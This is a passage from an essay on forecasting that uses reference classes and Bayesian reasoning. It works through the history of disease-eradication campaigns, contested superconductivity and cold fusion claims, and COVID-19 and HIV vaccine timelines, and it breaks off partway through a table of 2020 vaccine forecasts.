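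| Yaws | around 1950 | Penicillin injections | Still running, goal fading |
| Malaria | 1955 | DDT on indoor walls | Still the official goal, but in trouble |

The campaign against yellow fever looked promising at first. In 1901 William Gorgas, an American army doctor, rid Havana of the disease in eight months by attacking the mosquitoes that carry it. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, later took up the idea and expected to clear the Americas of yellow fever in about five years. Between April 1927 and March 1928 no country there reported a case. Then the disease broke out in Brazil and reached Rio de Janeiro, where nobody had seen it for 20 years.

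Malaria eradication also looked feasible. The insecticide DDT stays on a wall for months and kills mosquitoes that rest there after biting. By 1966, 59% of people in malarious areas lived where the campaign had stopped routine spraying because cases had become rare, up from 26% in 1959. But most of the progress came in places with fast-growing economies or with a season when mosquitoes don't breed, and the campaign had never included Africa south of the Sahara. The WHO conceded in 1969 that global eradication would not be possible for many years, and by 1973 the main donors had withdrawn.

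In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (2013), Klepac and D. A. Henderson, the American epidemiologist who led the smallpox campaign, count the hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria campaigns as failures that preceded smallpox eradication. All four did eventually fail, but by May 1966 only hookworm and yellow fever had clearly done so. Yaws was a borderline case, since officials were just then ceasing to speak of eradicating it. Malaria eradication had not yet clearly failed, so anyone who called it a failure then was making a forecast, though a good one.

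### A margin of two votes

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease from spreading at home by 1936, and Zhdanov thought the rest of the world could do the same within ten years. The WHO's member states adopted the goal unanimously at the 1959 World Health Assembly but provided little money for it. From 1959 to 1966, smallpox received 0.6% of the WHO's funds, while malaria received 27%.

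In 1966 the WHO's Director-General, Marcolino Candau, asked for $2.4 million for the first year of a stronger smallpox campaign. That came to less than $60,000 for each country that needed a programme. The budget needed 58 votes and got 60, with 26 against, the narrowest margin in the organisation's history.

The vote doesn't show how many governments expected the campaign to fail. Some opponents mainly disliked the size of the budget. The French delegate, for example, argued that it should not grow faster than the economies of the countries that paid most of it. Meanwhile, many delegates privately doubted that eradication would work but agreed that better control of smallpox would be useful.

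Most of the recorded doubts were about people and governments more than the virus. Two months after the vote, the WHO's director for South-East Asia wrote that eradication was "not likely to be achieved" there in the near future, because health services were weak and money was short. The microbiologist René Dubos had predicted in 1965 that eradication programmes would end up as "a curiosity item on library shelves". He thought people in most countries would rather buy a vaccination certificate than have the vaccine. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had helped pay for the malaria campaign and refused to pay for another.

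Candau's view is disputed. According to the official history, he told the WHO's regional directors in private, just after the vote, that he doubted eradication was feasible. He thought it depended on how far each country had developed its basic health services. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) points out that two people who worked under Candau described him in opposite ways. Henderson remembered him manoeuvring behind the scenes to derail the programme. Isao Arita, who later ran the smallpox unit, remembered him defending the goal before the WHO's Executive Board in January 1966. Both accounts could be true if Candau argued in public for a programme that he expected to fail. Henderson and Arita both helped to write the official history, so it is not an independent check on either memory.

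Bhattacharya and Campani also reject the common story that little happened until American help arrived in the mid-1960s. The official history's own figures support them. Smallpox was endemic, meaning that it spread continuously, in 59 countries in 1959 and 31 in early 1967.

Nobody could see this clearly in 1966, when the WHO was planning for 41 countries. Governments reported about 50,000 cases in 1965, but *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of the official history, puts the true number around then at 10 to 15 million a year. The reports therefore covered at most one case in 200.

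### One in six

The rule of succession, applied to four attempts with no successes, gives the smallpox campaign a 1/6 (17%) chance of success. Counting only hookworm and yellow fever, the two clear failures at the time, raises the estimate to 1/4 (25%).

Widening the reference class makes a bigger difference. By 1966 the United States had eliminated four livestock diseases through planned campaigns, beginning with a lung disease of cattle in the 1880s. Fred Soper, the best-known champion of eradication, had led teams that removed an African malaria mosquito from Brazil by 1940 and from Egypt by 1945. Most experts had considered the Brazilian campaign hopeless. Adding these six successes to the four failures gives 7/12, or 58%, under Laplace's rule of succession. But each of the six campaigns cleared an imported disease or mosquito from a single country or region, and in the livestock campaigns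 vets could slaughter infected herds.

Smallpox also had its own track record, having disappeared from one country after another. That record is easy to misread because eradication requires every country to succeed. If each of 31 countries independently had a 90% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed would be only 4%. That estimate is too pessimistic, though, because a country that failed could try again with help from countries that had already succeeded.

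### What had stopped the other campaigns

A different obstacle limited each of the four campaigns, but the estimate of one in six depends on counting them as repeated trials of the same thing.

Hookworm larvae live in soil and enter the body through the feet. Drugs reduced the number of worms people carried, but when researchers finally checked, almost as many people were infected as before. In 1932 researchers found that wild animals, chiefly monkeys, carried the yellow fever virus in the jungle, so it would have survived even if every city had got rid of its mosquitoes.

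Yaws is a disfiguring infection that one injection of penicillin cures. Campaign teams examined 160 million people, mostly by looking for sores, and treated 50 million. Henderson, in *Eradication*, notes that the campaign ran for ten years before anyone tested blood samples to check its progress. The tests showed that far more people than expected were infected without visible signs.

DDT did not stop malaria transmission everywhere. It worked poorly where mosquitoes bred all year, and some mosquitoes became resistant. In Mexico, the clay in mud walls absorbed the insecticide and broke it down. Wilbur Downs, who studied malaria there, raised this at a health ministry meeting in the early 1950s. By Downs's account, Soper strode over, took him by the neck and shook him, saying that such talk was holding back eradication around the world.

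Smallpox had none of these problems. It had no known animal host, and people who recovered were immune for life and did not carry the virus. Almost anyone could recognise the rash, and people infected without symptoms did not pass the disease on. One dose of vaccine protected for years, and a freeze-dried version could survive more than a month at 37°C.

Most of this was known at the time. Zhdanov had argued in 1958 that smallpox would be much easier to eradicate than any other infectious disease, and delegates from Ecuador and the Netherlands suggested that eradicating it might be more feasible than eradicating malaria.

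A sceptic could still have replied that earlier diseases had also looked suitable for eradication at the start, and that smallpox might have an undiscovered obstacle too. Gorgas didn't know that monkeys carried yellow fever, and the yaws teams didn't know about the hidden infections. In the early 1970s, laboratories in the Netherlands and the Soviet Union seemed to have found the smallpox virus in animals, but the samples turned out to be contaminated.

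In 1966, the best evidence against a hidden animal host was that smallpox had already disappeared from Europe, North America and the Soviet Union, and came back only when travellers brought it. An animal host in those places would have caused cases that nobody could trace. This evidence could not rule out a host that lived only in Africa or Asia, but there had been no evidence on that scale against an animal host for yaws or yellow fever.

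Suppose a forecaster in 1966 gave a 70% chance that the biology was as favourable as it looked, and a 50% chance that poor countries and reluctant donors would finish the work. Multiplying these gives 35%, about twice the naive estimate. The earlier campaigns were useful evidence about the second probability, because they had depended on the same governments and donors.

### From mass vaccination to searching for cases

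Until the mid-1960s the WHO relied on mass vaccination. An outbreak dies out if each case causes, on average, fewer than one more. Suppose a case would infect five people if nobody were immune. Successfully vaccinating 80% of the population leaves an average of one of those five unprotected, so the outbreak stops growing. In a crowded district where a case would infect eight people, the same coverage leaves an average of 1.6 unprotected, so the outbreak keeps growing.

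The WHO did aim for 80%, but not because of any such calculation. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, calls the figure arbitrary. In 1964 an expert committee raised the target to 100%, because smallpox persisted in parts of India where the number of vaccinations equalled 80% of the population or more. But vaccinators there had often used weak vaccine and had repeatedly vaccinated the people who were easiest to reach. Weak vaccine was also a problem outside India. Henderson and Klepac report that perhaps 80% of the vaccine intended for the campaign in 1967 was seriously substandard. Delegates had been asking since 1954 why smallpox survived big vaccination drives, and bad vaccine, which better laboratories could fix, was a large part of the answer.

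Surveillance and containment, the new part of the 1966 plan, targeted cases instead of whole populations. Every health post reported its smallpox cases every week, even if there were none. When a post reported a case, a team isolated the patient, usually at home, and vaccinated the household, other contacts and the neighbours. The team then asked where the patient had caught the disease and went there to do the same. In Brazil, following up one reported case uncovered 50 others on average.

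This suited smallpox unusually well. Patients became infectious only when the rash appeared, and mostly infected people they met face to face. Those people took 10 to 12 days to fall ill, which gave a team time to act. The number of outbreaks was also manageable. With two weeks between successive cases, even a chain of infection that never branches produces about 26 cases a year, so a country with 500 cases a year can have no more than about 20 chains.

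The basic idea was old. The English city of Leicester had long controlled smallpox by finding and isolating cases, and Zhdanov's 1958 report recommended the city's system. Work in eastern Nigeria in 1967 and in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1968 showed that the method could stop transmission quickly. From 1969 the WHO's smallpox staff asked countries to prioritize this method over mass vaccination, and in 1972 they proposed dropping mass vaccination altogether. They knew this was too extreme but thought national officials would not change their approach otherwise.

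Containment was only one reason the campaign succeeded. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* estimates that mass vaccination alone would probably have eliminated smallpox in South America and most of Africa, though not in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated the disease before they set up containment programmes. Henderson ranked reliable, heat-stable vaccine and a better way of giving it above containment. A new two-pronged needle needed only a quarter of the usual dose, and a vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes.

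### The path to the last case

The campaign began in January 1967. Its first big success came in western and central Africa, which had some of the world's highest smallpox rates and weakest health services. Seventeen of the 21 countries there were free of the disease within two years, and the last cases in the region occurred in 1970. This was strong evidence against Candau's view that eradication would have to wait for better basic health services. Brazil had its last cases in 1971, and Indonesia and Afghanistan had theirs in 1972.

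Smallpox could also return after a country had stopped it. Bangladesh ended transmission in 1970, but the disease came back in 1972, when refugees came home after the war of independence. Some governments hid outbreaks. By late 1973 smallpox was endemic in only five countries, but these included the huge populations of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

In India, health workers often suppressed reports of smallpox because their supervisors took a case as proof of poor vaccination. The programme therefore stopped waiting for reports and sent more than 100,000 health workers to every village, and later every house, in searches that took about ten days each. They carried a picture of a child with smallpox and offered a reward for news of a case. After the first search, supervisors reported that workers had covered 90% of villages, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. Independent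 teams found that the true figure was less than half. The programme then made such checks routine and repeated any search that fell short.

Pakistan stopped transmission in 1974, and India, Nepal and Bangladesh did so in 1975. Ethiopia followed in August 1976, during a civil war, but the disease had already spread to Somalia. The last natural case, on 26 October 1977, was an unvaccinated hospital employee in the Somali port of Merka.

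The campaign took ten months longer than its ten-year plan. It cost about $298 million, two-thirds more than the 1966 estimate, which made no allowance for inflation. This was good forecasting by the standards of the projects that Kahneman and Flyvbjerg describe, but even the people in charge had not been sure of success. Henderson called the ten-year plan "little more than a theoretical hope" and said there was no real confidence until 1975. He later maintained that eradication had succeeded by the narrowest of margins. A sceptic who had given it a 25% chance in 1966 could cite that narrow margin in defence of the estimate.

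### Was smallpox a misleading precedent?

Once smallpox was gone, eradication had succeeded in one of five attempts, and the rule of succession gave a 2/7, or 29%, chance of eradicating the next disease. Many people were far more hopeful. In 1980, soon after the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated, experts met near Washington to discuss what to eradicate next. Their suggestions ranged from measles to gum disease. Henderson and the Australian virologist Frank Fenner, who had led the commission that certified the end of smallpox, gave the opening talks. Both said there was no suitable candidate, and Henderson recalls that neither of them was invited to the later meetings.

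In 1988 the World Health Assembly decided to eradicate polio by the year 2000. Like smallpox, polio has no animal host, but it differs in most other ways that matter for eradication. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so by the time a containment team finds one paralysed child, the virus has already infected many others. The oral vaccine spoils without refrigeration and takes at least three doses. In rare cases the weakened virus in the vaccine can regain its strength and start outbreaks.

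*Lessons and Benefits* described most of these difficulties in the year of the decision. It warned that any campaign technically harder or less well supported than the one against smallpox would be doubtful. Henderson later called the decision "an emotional rather than a rational" one, made without a plan or a budget.

Polio was disappearing from the Americas, which gave the planners a better argument than the smallpox precedent. Countries there had aimed to eliminate it by 1990 and missed that target by only about eight months. But malaria campaigns had also succeeded first in the easier regions.

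The 2000 target is now 26 years past, and wild polio is still endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. There were 52 cases worldwide in 2025 (Herriman, 2026, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*) and another 48 by 24 October 2026 (The Sentinel, 2026, *World Polio Day 2026*). Afghanistan had 42 of those 48, twice its total for 2025. Health officials there blame the return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, 2026, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*). In Pakistan cases have fallen sharply, and in July the WHO spoke of a "historic opportunity" to end polio there (Ahmed, 2026, *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*).

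The campaign to eradicate polio began 38 years ago, in 1988, so the waiting-time rule gives it a 20% chance of succeeding within the next ten years. That is probably too low, because two of the three types of wild poliovirus have already died out. But a small number of cases doesn't mean that eradication is near, since the world had only six in 2021 and the virus still hasn't been eradicated.

Guinea worm is a parasite that people swallow in pond water and that emerges about a year later through a painful blister. In 1986 the Assembly called for its elimination without setting a date, and in 1991 it set a target of 1995. There is no vaccine, but villagers can filter their water and keep patients out of ponds. Henderson considered it the one good candidate for eradication after smallpox. Cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024. The WHO certifies a country only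 after three years without a case, so the disease cannot be officially eradicated by the end of 2026. The biggest obstacle is infection in dogs, which the planners of the 1980s didn't expect. Health workers in Chad have found large numbers of infected dogs since 2012, much as researchers had once found yellow fever in monkeys.

The smallpox precedent misled people who took it as proof that good organisation could eradicate almost any disease. Soper had believed the same about malaria. Smallpox showed that a disease with unusually favourable biology could be eradicated, which is little help in predicting when polio will end. Nor does a missed deadline mean the effort was wasted. Polio paralysed some 350,000 people a year in the late 1980s, and the campaign has since prevented most such cases, even if it never eradicates the disease.

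Rinderpest, a cattle plague, is the only other disease that people have eradicated, and it closely resembled smallpox. Infected animals fell visibly ill and either died or became immune for life. One dose of vaccine gave lasting protection, and by the 1990s vaccinators had a version they could carry without refrigeration. Wild buffalo could catch the virus, but it died out among them once cattle stopped passing it on. The global programme began in 1994 and aimed to eradicate the disease by 2010. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and the official declaration of eradication followed in 2011.

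## High-temperature superconductors, cold fusion and LK-99

It took eleven years to show that doubters of the smallpox campaign were wrong. Doubts about a laboratory result can usually be settled faster, because other laboratories can repeat the experiment. In 1986 two physicists near Zurich reported signs of superconductivity at a temperature that many colleagues thought impossible. In 1989 two chemists in Utah reported nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water, and in 2023 a team in Seoul reported a superconductor that worked above the boiling point of water. Past experience counted against all three claims when they were announced, but only the first was right.

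A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below its critical temperature. It also pushes magnetic fields out of its interior, which is called the Meissner effect. In ordinary metals, vibrations of the crystal make electrons attract each other weakly and form pairs, which can move without losing energy until heat breaks them up. Physicists measure critical temperatures in kelvin (K), or degrees Celsius above absolute zero. Room temperature is about 295 K, and nitrogen boils at 77 K.

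### A slow climb and a supposed ceiling

In 1911, mercury became the first known superconductor, with a critical temperature of 4.2 K. By the mid-1970s the record was 23.2 K, according to *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026). The record then stopped rising. It had risen by an average of 0.3 K a year since 1911, and at that pace it would have taken another 900 years to reach room temperature.

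*Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (Sadovskii, 2025) describes a common belief in 1986 that vibrations could not pair electrons above 30 or 40 K. *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* explains the difference between two separate arguments for a ceiling.

Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson made a mechanism argument in 1972. They reasoned that the attraction between electrons, λ, cannot exceed their repulsion, or the crystal would deform by itself. Mazin (2007), in *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity*, restates the argument with a later formula, in which the highest possible critical temperature is

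E × e^−(4 + 3/λ),

where E is the energy scale of the repulsion, expressed as a temperature. If E is 50,000 K, the ceiling is 46 K when λ is 1 and 17 K when λ is 0.75. But the starting assumption was false. The Soviet physicist David Kirzhnits proved in 1976 that a crystal can be stable with a stronger attraction, and he and his colleagues later showed that many ordinary materials are. Cohen eventually accepted this, but Anderson never did.

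William McMillan based the figure of 30 to 40 K on the strength of the attraction in the metals he had studied. His ceiling was therefore partly an extrapolation from known superconductors, although people repeated it as if it were a law of nature. Neither argument covered materials in which something other than vibrations pairs the electrons.

Sceptics could also point to earlier false alarms. In the 1970s Aleksander Rusakov, a physicist in Moscow, saw resistance fall suddenly in copper chloride at temperatures up to 90 K. He could not reproduce the effect reliably, but a senior colleague insisted on publishing. Mazin recalls that the effect became harder to find as the samples improved. He now suspects that Rusakov's worst samples contained traces of a real superconductor, of the kind discovered in Zurich a few years later.

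### Zurich, 1986

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, oxide specialists at IBM's laboratory in Rüschlikon, took the stalled record as a reason to stop looking among metals and began testing oxides in 1983. *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), their Nobel lecture, describes more than two years of failure with nickel compounds. Late in 1985, Bednorz read a French paper on an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper being studied as a catalyst. In January 1986 he cooled a sample and saw its resistance fall by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, the pair had varied the recipe and raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K.

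They knew how many earlier reports had come to nothing, so they looked for other explanations. One was that the oxide was changing from one metallic state to another. But a larger current made the drop in resistance begin at a lower temperature, as it does in a superconductor. In April they submitted a paper with the word "Possible" in its title. The claim was modest because the resistance reached zero only at around 10 K and they did not yet have an instrument to detect the Meissner effect. When the instrument was ready in September, they practised on lead, a known superconductor, and then found the effect in their own samples.

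Audiences were still sceptical that autumn. At the end of November Bednorz and Müller learned from a newspaper that a group at the University of Tokyo had repeated their experiment. Paul Chu's group in Houston also confirmed the result, and raised the critical temperature to almost 50 K by squeezing the material. Early in 1987 Chu and his collaborators replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 92 K. Dozens of groups repeated this, and it took only days to identify the compound responsible. Europhysics News' *The Prizes of High T* (1988) mentions that working do-it-yourself recipes soon appeared in print.

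Grace observes that the 1986 material surprised theorists more than it broke the trend. *AI Impacts historic trends in technological progress* rates it as a 26-year discontinuity. Between 1911 and 1986 the record rose from 4.2 K to 35 K, or about 0.41 K a year. The yttrium compound caused a larger discontinuity, adding 58 K in one year, which equals about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

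Physicists had good reason to doubt the first paper in April 1986, since it reported an incomplete drop in resistance from one laboratory. By December, two other laboratories had confirmed the result and the Meissner effect had been observed, so physicists who still doubted it were giving too much weight to earlier failures.

### Utah, 1989

On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion at room temperature. Conventional fusion research was attempting it at 100 million degrees. The two chemists had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen, to make deuterium soak into a palladium electrode. Their paper reported more than 10 watts of unexplained heat per cubic centimetre of palladium, lasting over 120 hours. They argued that no chemical reaction could release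 that much heat.

Physicists objected that the cell gave off far too few neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, and the average energy released is about 3.7 MeV. One watt therefore requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would produce nearly a trillion neutrons a second and kill anyone who stayed beside the cell for a few hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 a second. Physicists at MIT soon showed that even the evidence for those was faulty, because the gamma rays that were supposed to reveal them had the wrong spectrum.

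Fleischmann and Pons replied that most of the heat must come from an unknown nuclear process. That made the claim much less likely, because deuterium nuclei would have to fuse fast enough to heat a jar and do so without the products that physicists had measured in every earlier experiment. The theorists Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated that in deuterium gas with the mass of the Sun, a few pairs of nuclei would fuse each year at low temperature. Palladium doesn't help, because deuterium nuclei sit farther apart in it than in a molecule of the gas.

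Cold fusion also had a discouraging precedent. In 1926 two chemists in Berlin, Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters, announced that palladium had turned hydrogen into helium. They withdrew the claim the next year, after finding that the helium had come from the air and their glassware.

Measuring the heat was hard because the "excess" was a small difference between large quantities. Some of the electrical power splits heavy water into gases, which carry energy out of the cell. At a current of one ampere, this takes about 1.5 watts. If the gases instead recombine inside the cell, an experimenter who still allows for that loss will find up to 1.5 watts of excess heat that doesn't exist.

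The first reports were confirmations, with a group at Texas A&M University reporting excess heat on 10 April and one at Georgia Tech reporting neutrons the same day. Georgia Tech withdrew its report within days because its detector had been responding to warmth. On 1 May Nathan Lewis and colleagues from Caltech told a meeting of physicists in Baltimore that they had found neither excess heat nor neutrons. Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, ran a large set of cells with advice from Fleischmann, found nothing and gave up in June.

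The US Department of Energy asked a panel to review the evidence for cold fusion. In November the panel reported that the experiments gave no convincing evidence that cold fusion would be a useful energy source or that the claimed heat came from a nuclear process. Some laboratories still reported excess heat, but not consistently, and the neutrons were far too few to account for it. The panel advised against a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments that might settle the remaining disagreements.

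### Seoul, 2023

LK-99 is a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. In late July 2023, a team led by Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim at a start-up in Seoul posted two papers saying it superconducts at normal pressure and at temperatures up to at least 400 K (127°C). The record at normal pressure was then 133 K. The team had seen the compound's resistivity fall sharply and released a video of a sample partly levitating over a magnet.

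On the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket, where the price of a contract serves as an estimate of probability, traders at first gave the LK-99 claim roughly one chance in five. Around 1 August the price briefly rose to about even odds, although no laboratory had replicated the result. By the middle of the month it was well below one in ten. Traders were reacting to videos of floating specks and to computer calculations that found a promising electronic structure. The calculations relied on guesses about how the atoms were arranged, and the videos could have come from anyone. Moving from one in five to even odds requires evidence four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and this evidence was much weaker.

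Dan Garisto described in *Nature* how researchers explained the data. The video already looked suspicious because one edge of the sample seemed to stick to the magnet, while a superconductor can hover freely or even hang upside down. Derrick VanGennep, a former physicist, imitated the effect with a pellet of graphite and iron filings. On 7 August, a group at Peking University reported that its own samples half-levitated because they were slightly magnetic, in the same way that iron is magnetic.

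The drop in resistivity came from copper sulfide in the sample. The Seoul team had reported the drop at 104.8°C. Prashant Jain, an American chemist who works on copper sulfide, recognised the temperature because copper sulfide changes structure at about 104°C and its resistivity falls steeply. The recipe for LK-99 leaves behind 17 parts of copper and 5 of sulfur for every part of the compound, and the team had reported copper sulfide in its sample. On 8 August the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported testing this directly. A sample with 5% copper sulfide showed no drop, while one with 70% showed a steep drop near 112°C. Six days later a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart announced pure crystals of LK-99, which were transparent, purple and insulating, with a resistance in the millions of ohms.

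In Zurich, better samples had made the effect clearer and raised the temperature at which it appeared. The effect reported in LK-99 disappeared in pure samples, as Rusakov's had in copper chloride.

### What one replication is worth

Claims of room-temperature superconductivity had a poor record before LK-99. Scientific American lists hints of it in the yttrium compound, in copper chloride, in sandwiches of aluminium and carbon, and in compounds based on ammonia, all of which proved illusory. A forecaster who had seen about fifty such claims fail and none succeed would, by the rule of succession, give a new one about a 2% chance of being right.

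Suppose also that a competent laboratory succeeds 60% of the time when repeating a true result, since the recipe may be difficult, and mistakenly reports success 5% of the time when repeating a false one. A reported success is then 12 times as likely if the claim is true. It changes the odds from 1:49 to 12:49, raising the chance that the claim is true from 2% to 20%. A second independent success raises it to 75%, and a third to 97%.

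A failure is 40% likely if the claim is true and 95% likely if it is false, so each failure multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.42. One failure lowers the chance that the claim is true from 2% to 0.9%, and five in a row lower it to about 0.03%. With these error rates, it takes three failures to cancel one success.

By this calculation, the Tokyo and Houston results alone should have raised a sceptic's confidence in the Zurich oxide claim from 2% to 75%. But the calculation works only if the forecaster hears about every attempt. If 20 laboratories try to repeat a false result and only those that appear to succeed announce it, there is a 64% chance of at least one announcement. A forecaster who learns only that somebody has confirmed the claim should therefore raise its probability from 2% to just 3% or so. Cold fusion was in roughly this position in April 1989, when laboratories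 all over the world were trying to reproduce it and the first to report were those that thought they had seen an effect.

The laboratories must also be unlikely to make the same mistake. Anyone who followed the Seoul recipe closely was likely to make copper sulfide too, and would then have seen the same drop in resistance whether or not LK-99 was a superconductor. Repeating that measurement therefore provided almost no evidence, and the useful experiments were those that changed the amount of copper sulfide.

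### Doubting a claim and testing it

Fermi thought fission was unlikely to release neutrons, but he measured them anyway. Most of the people who refuted LK-99 presumably expected to find nothing either, but a sample took only days to make in a furnace, and a real room-temperature superconductor would have been enormously valuable. The Department of Energy panel was similarly unconvinced by cold fusion but still supported some careful experiments.

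People can also believe a result before it has been tested enough. Within weeks of the Utah announcement, the state legislature set aside $5 million for cold fusion research. It would have done better to start by spending a few thousand dollars on measuring neutrons.

Testing a claim also becomes less worthwhile as failures accumulate, though it need not stop. Google later paid about 30 researchers to look for cold fusion again with modern equipment. In 2019 they reported that they had found no evidence of it but had learned some useful things about palladium. Physicists who declined to join them were not being closed-minded, since attempts to confirm the claim had by then been failing for thirty years.

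### Records and claims in 2025 and 2026

The record superconducting temperature at normal pressure stood at 133 K from 1993 until March 2026, when Deng and Chu's group in Houston announced 151 K. They squeezed a mercury-based copper oxide to about 190,000 times atmospheric pressure, cooled it to 4.2 K, and then released the pressure suddenly, which preserved part of the gain from pressure. That gain is fragile, and one sample's transition temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after the sample had warmed to room temperature. Another sample seemed to superconduct at 172 K, but Deng and colleagues could not repeat this despite many attempts, so they reported it as unresolved and did not count it as the record.

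Hydrogen-rich compounds under extreme pressure superconduct at much higher temperatures. In October 2025 a Chinese team reported superconductivity at up to 298 K, about 25°C, in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen at about 2.6 million atmospheres. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe thirteen runs that they consider reproducible. The resistance fell to zero in two of the cells, and a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as expected in a superconductor. They did not measure the Meissner effect, because the samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across. An outside researcher quoted in Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room temperature superconductivity at high pressures* thought the X-ray data left some doubt about which structure was superconducting.

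The prior for this claim depends on the reference class. Recent room-temperature claims have done badly. Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, reported superconductivity at 288 K under high pressure in 2020, and *Nature* retracted the paper in 2022. In 2023 he reported superconductivity at 294 K and a much lower pressure. *Controversy Clouds Real Progress in Superconductor Research*, published in *Engineering*, describes how other groups failed to replicate that result.

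Hydrogen compounds that theorists predicted have a much better record. Theorists proposed a calcium compound in 2012, and experimenters confirmed it a decade later, with a critical temperature above 200 K. A lanthanum compound reached about 250 K. The new claim is also of this kind, since the same team had calculated a critical temperature of 296 K before making the material. Its prior should be far higher than LK-99's, perhaps 50% or more, but a separate laboratory still needs to confirm it. Few laboratories can reach such pressures, so confirmation may take much longer than the three weeks needed to settle the LK-99 claim.

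Even if the result is right, nobody can build a power cable that has to stay at millions of atmospheres. In *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?* (Lee, 2026), Hanyu Liu, a member of the Chinese team, says a room-temperature superconductor for consumer electronics is unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

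## Vaccines for COVID-19 and HIV

Doubts about a quick COVID-19 vaccine were mostly about timing, whereas physicists who doubted cold fusion thought it couldn't happen at all. In early 2020, American officials hoped for a vaccine in 12 to 18 months. Sceptics replied that no entirely new vaccine had ever taken less than about four years to develop. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020. With HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, the optimists were wrong. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty-two years later, no country has licensed one.

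### How long vaccines took, and how often they failed

The four-year record was for the mumps vaccine. Simons Foundation's *Scabs and Failure* (2021) dates the work from 1963, when Maurice Hilleman of the drug company Merck began it.

Other vaccines took much longer, though sources disagree on how long. For rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, *From Bench to the Clinic* gives 15 years and Discover's *The Time of Trials* gives 25. For HPV, which causes cervical cancer, *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* gives 15 years and Discover gives 26. The shorter figures probably count from the first application to test the vaccine in people, and the longer ones from earlier laboratory work. Barney Graham, a senior vaccine researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, told Discover he had never seen a vaccine take less than about 20 years.

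Estimates of how often candidates succeed vary even more. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) puts the chance of reaching the market at 6% for vaccines entering animal tests, with an average wait of 10.7 years. Candidates that pass those tests go through three phases of human trials, with dozens of volunteers, then hundreds, then thousands. *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2020) counts from the first phase and reports a success rate of 39.6% when a company was involved and 6.8% when none was. *Probability of Success and Timelines for the Development of Vaccines* (MacPherson, Hutchinson and colleagues) covers only emerging viral diseases. About 10% of the candidates it tracks won American approval within ten years of starting phase 2, or 3.2%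 when pandemic flu vaccines are excluded.

All these figures are for a single candidate, and the world needed only one to work. If 20 candidates each have an independent 6% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 71%. But candidates for the same disease tend to fail together. MacPherson and colleagues counted 60 HIV candidates and no approvals. At their average approval rate of about 7% from phase 1, 60 independent candidates would all fail only about 1% of the time, although some of the 60 were too recent to have finished. A forecaster in 2020 therefore needed to know whether the new virus was as difficult as HIV, and couldn't learn that from the average for all candidates.

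### Forecasts during 2020

*How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* (Thompson, 2020), published in The New York Times on 30 April, concluded that a vaccine probably wouldn't arrive "any time soon". It cited the four-year record, the lack of any human coronavirus vaccine and the approval rate of under 10% for drugs entering trials. That rate covered drugs of every kind. Two weeks later, Lo and colleagues published a rate four times as high for company-backed vaccines.

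Still, much of Thompson's article describes ways to get a vaccine sooner, and it mentions that essential workers might get one before the end of the year. Its experts were more pessimistic. Robert van Exan, who had worked in the vaccine industry for decades, expected no approval before 2021 or 2022 and called even that "very optimistic".

Officials grew more hopeful that spring. In mid-May the head of the American vaccine programme called January 2021 a "credible objective" for a vaccine, according to The New York Times' *Trump Vows Vaccine by End of Year, and Mobilizes Military to Help* (2020). Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, had estimated 12 to 18 months. Law (2020) reported in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* that by late May he saw a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year.

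Two groups of forecasters gave probabilities or dates that can be tracked through the year. Good Judgment, a company that pays people with strong forecasting records, asked when the United States would have distributed enough doses for 25 million people. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say* gives its May figure, and an essay in UnHerd gives the later ones. McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, surveyed a panel of scientists and top forecasters from the website Metaculus. They asked about any American or European approval in June and July, and about American emergency authorisation after that.

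| Month in 2020 | Good Judgment: doses for 25 million before April 2021 | Panel: median date of first approval |
|---|---|---|
| May | 9% | |
| June | | May 2021 |
| July | | April 2021 |
| August | | February 2021 |
| September | 70% | January 2021 |
| December | 98% | |

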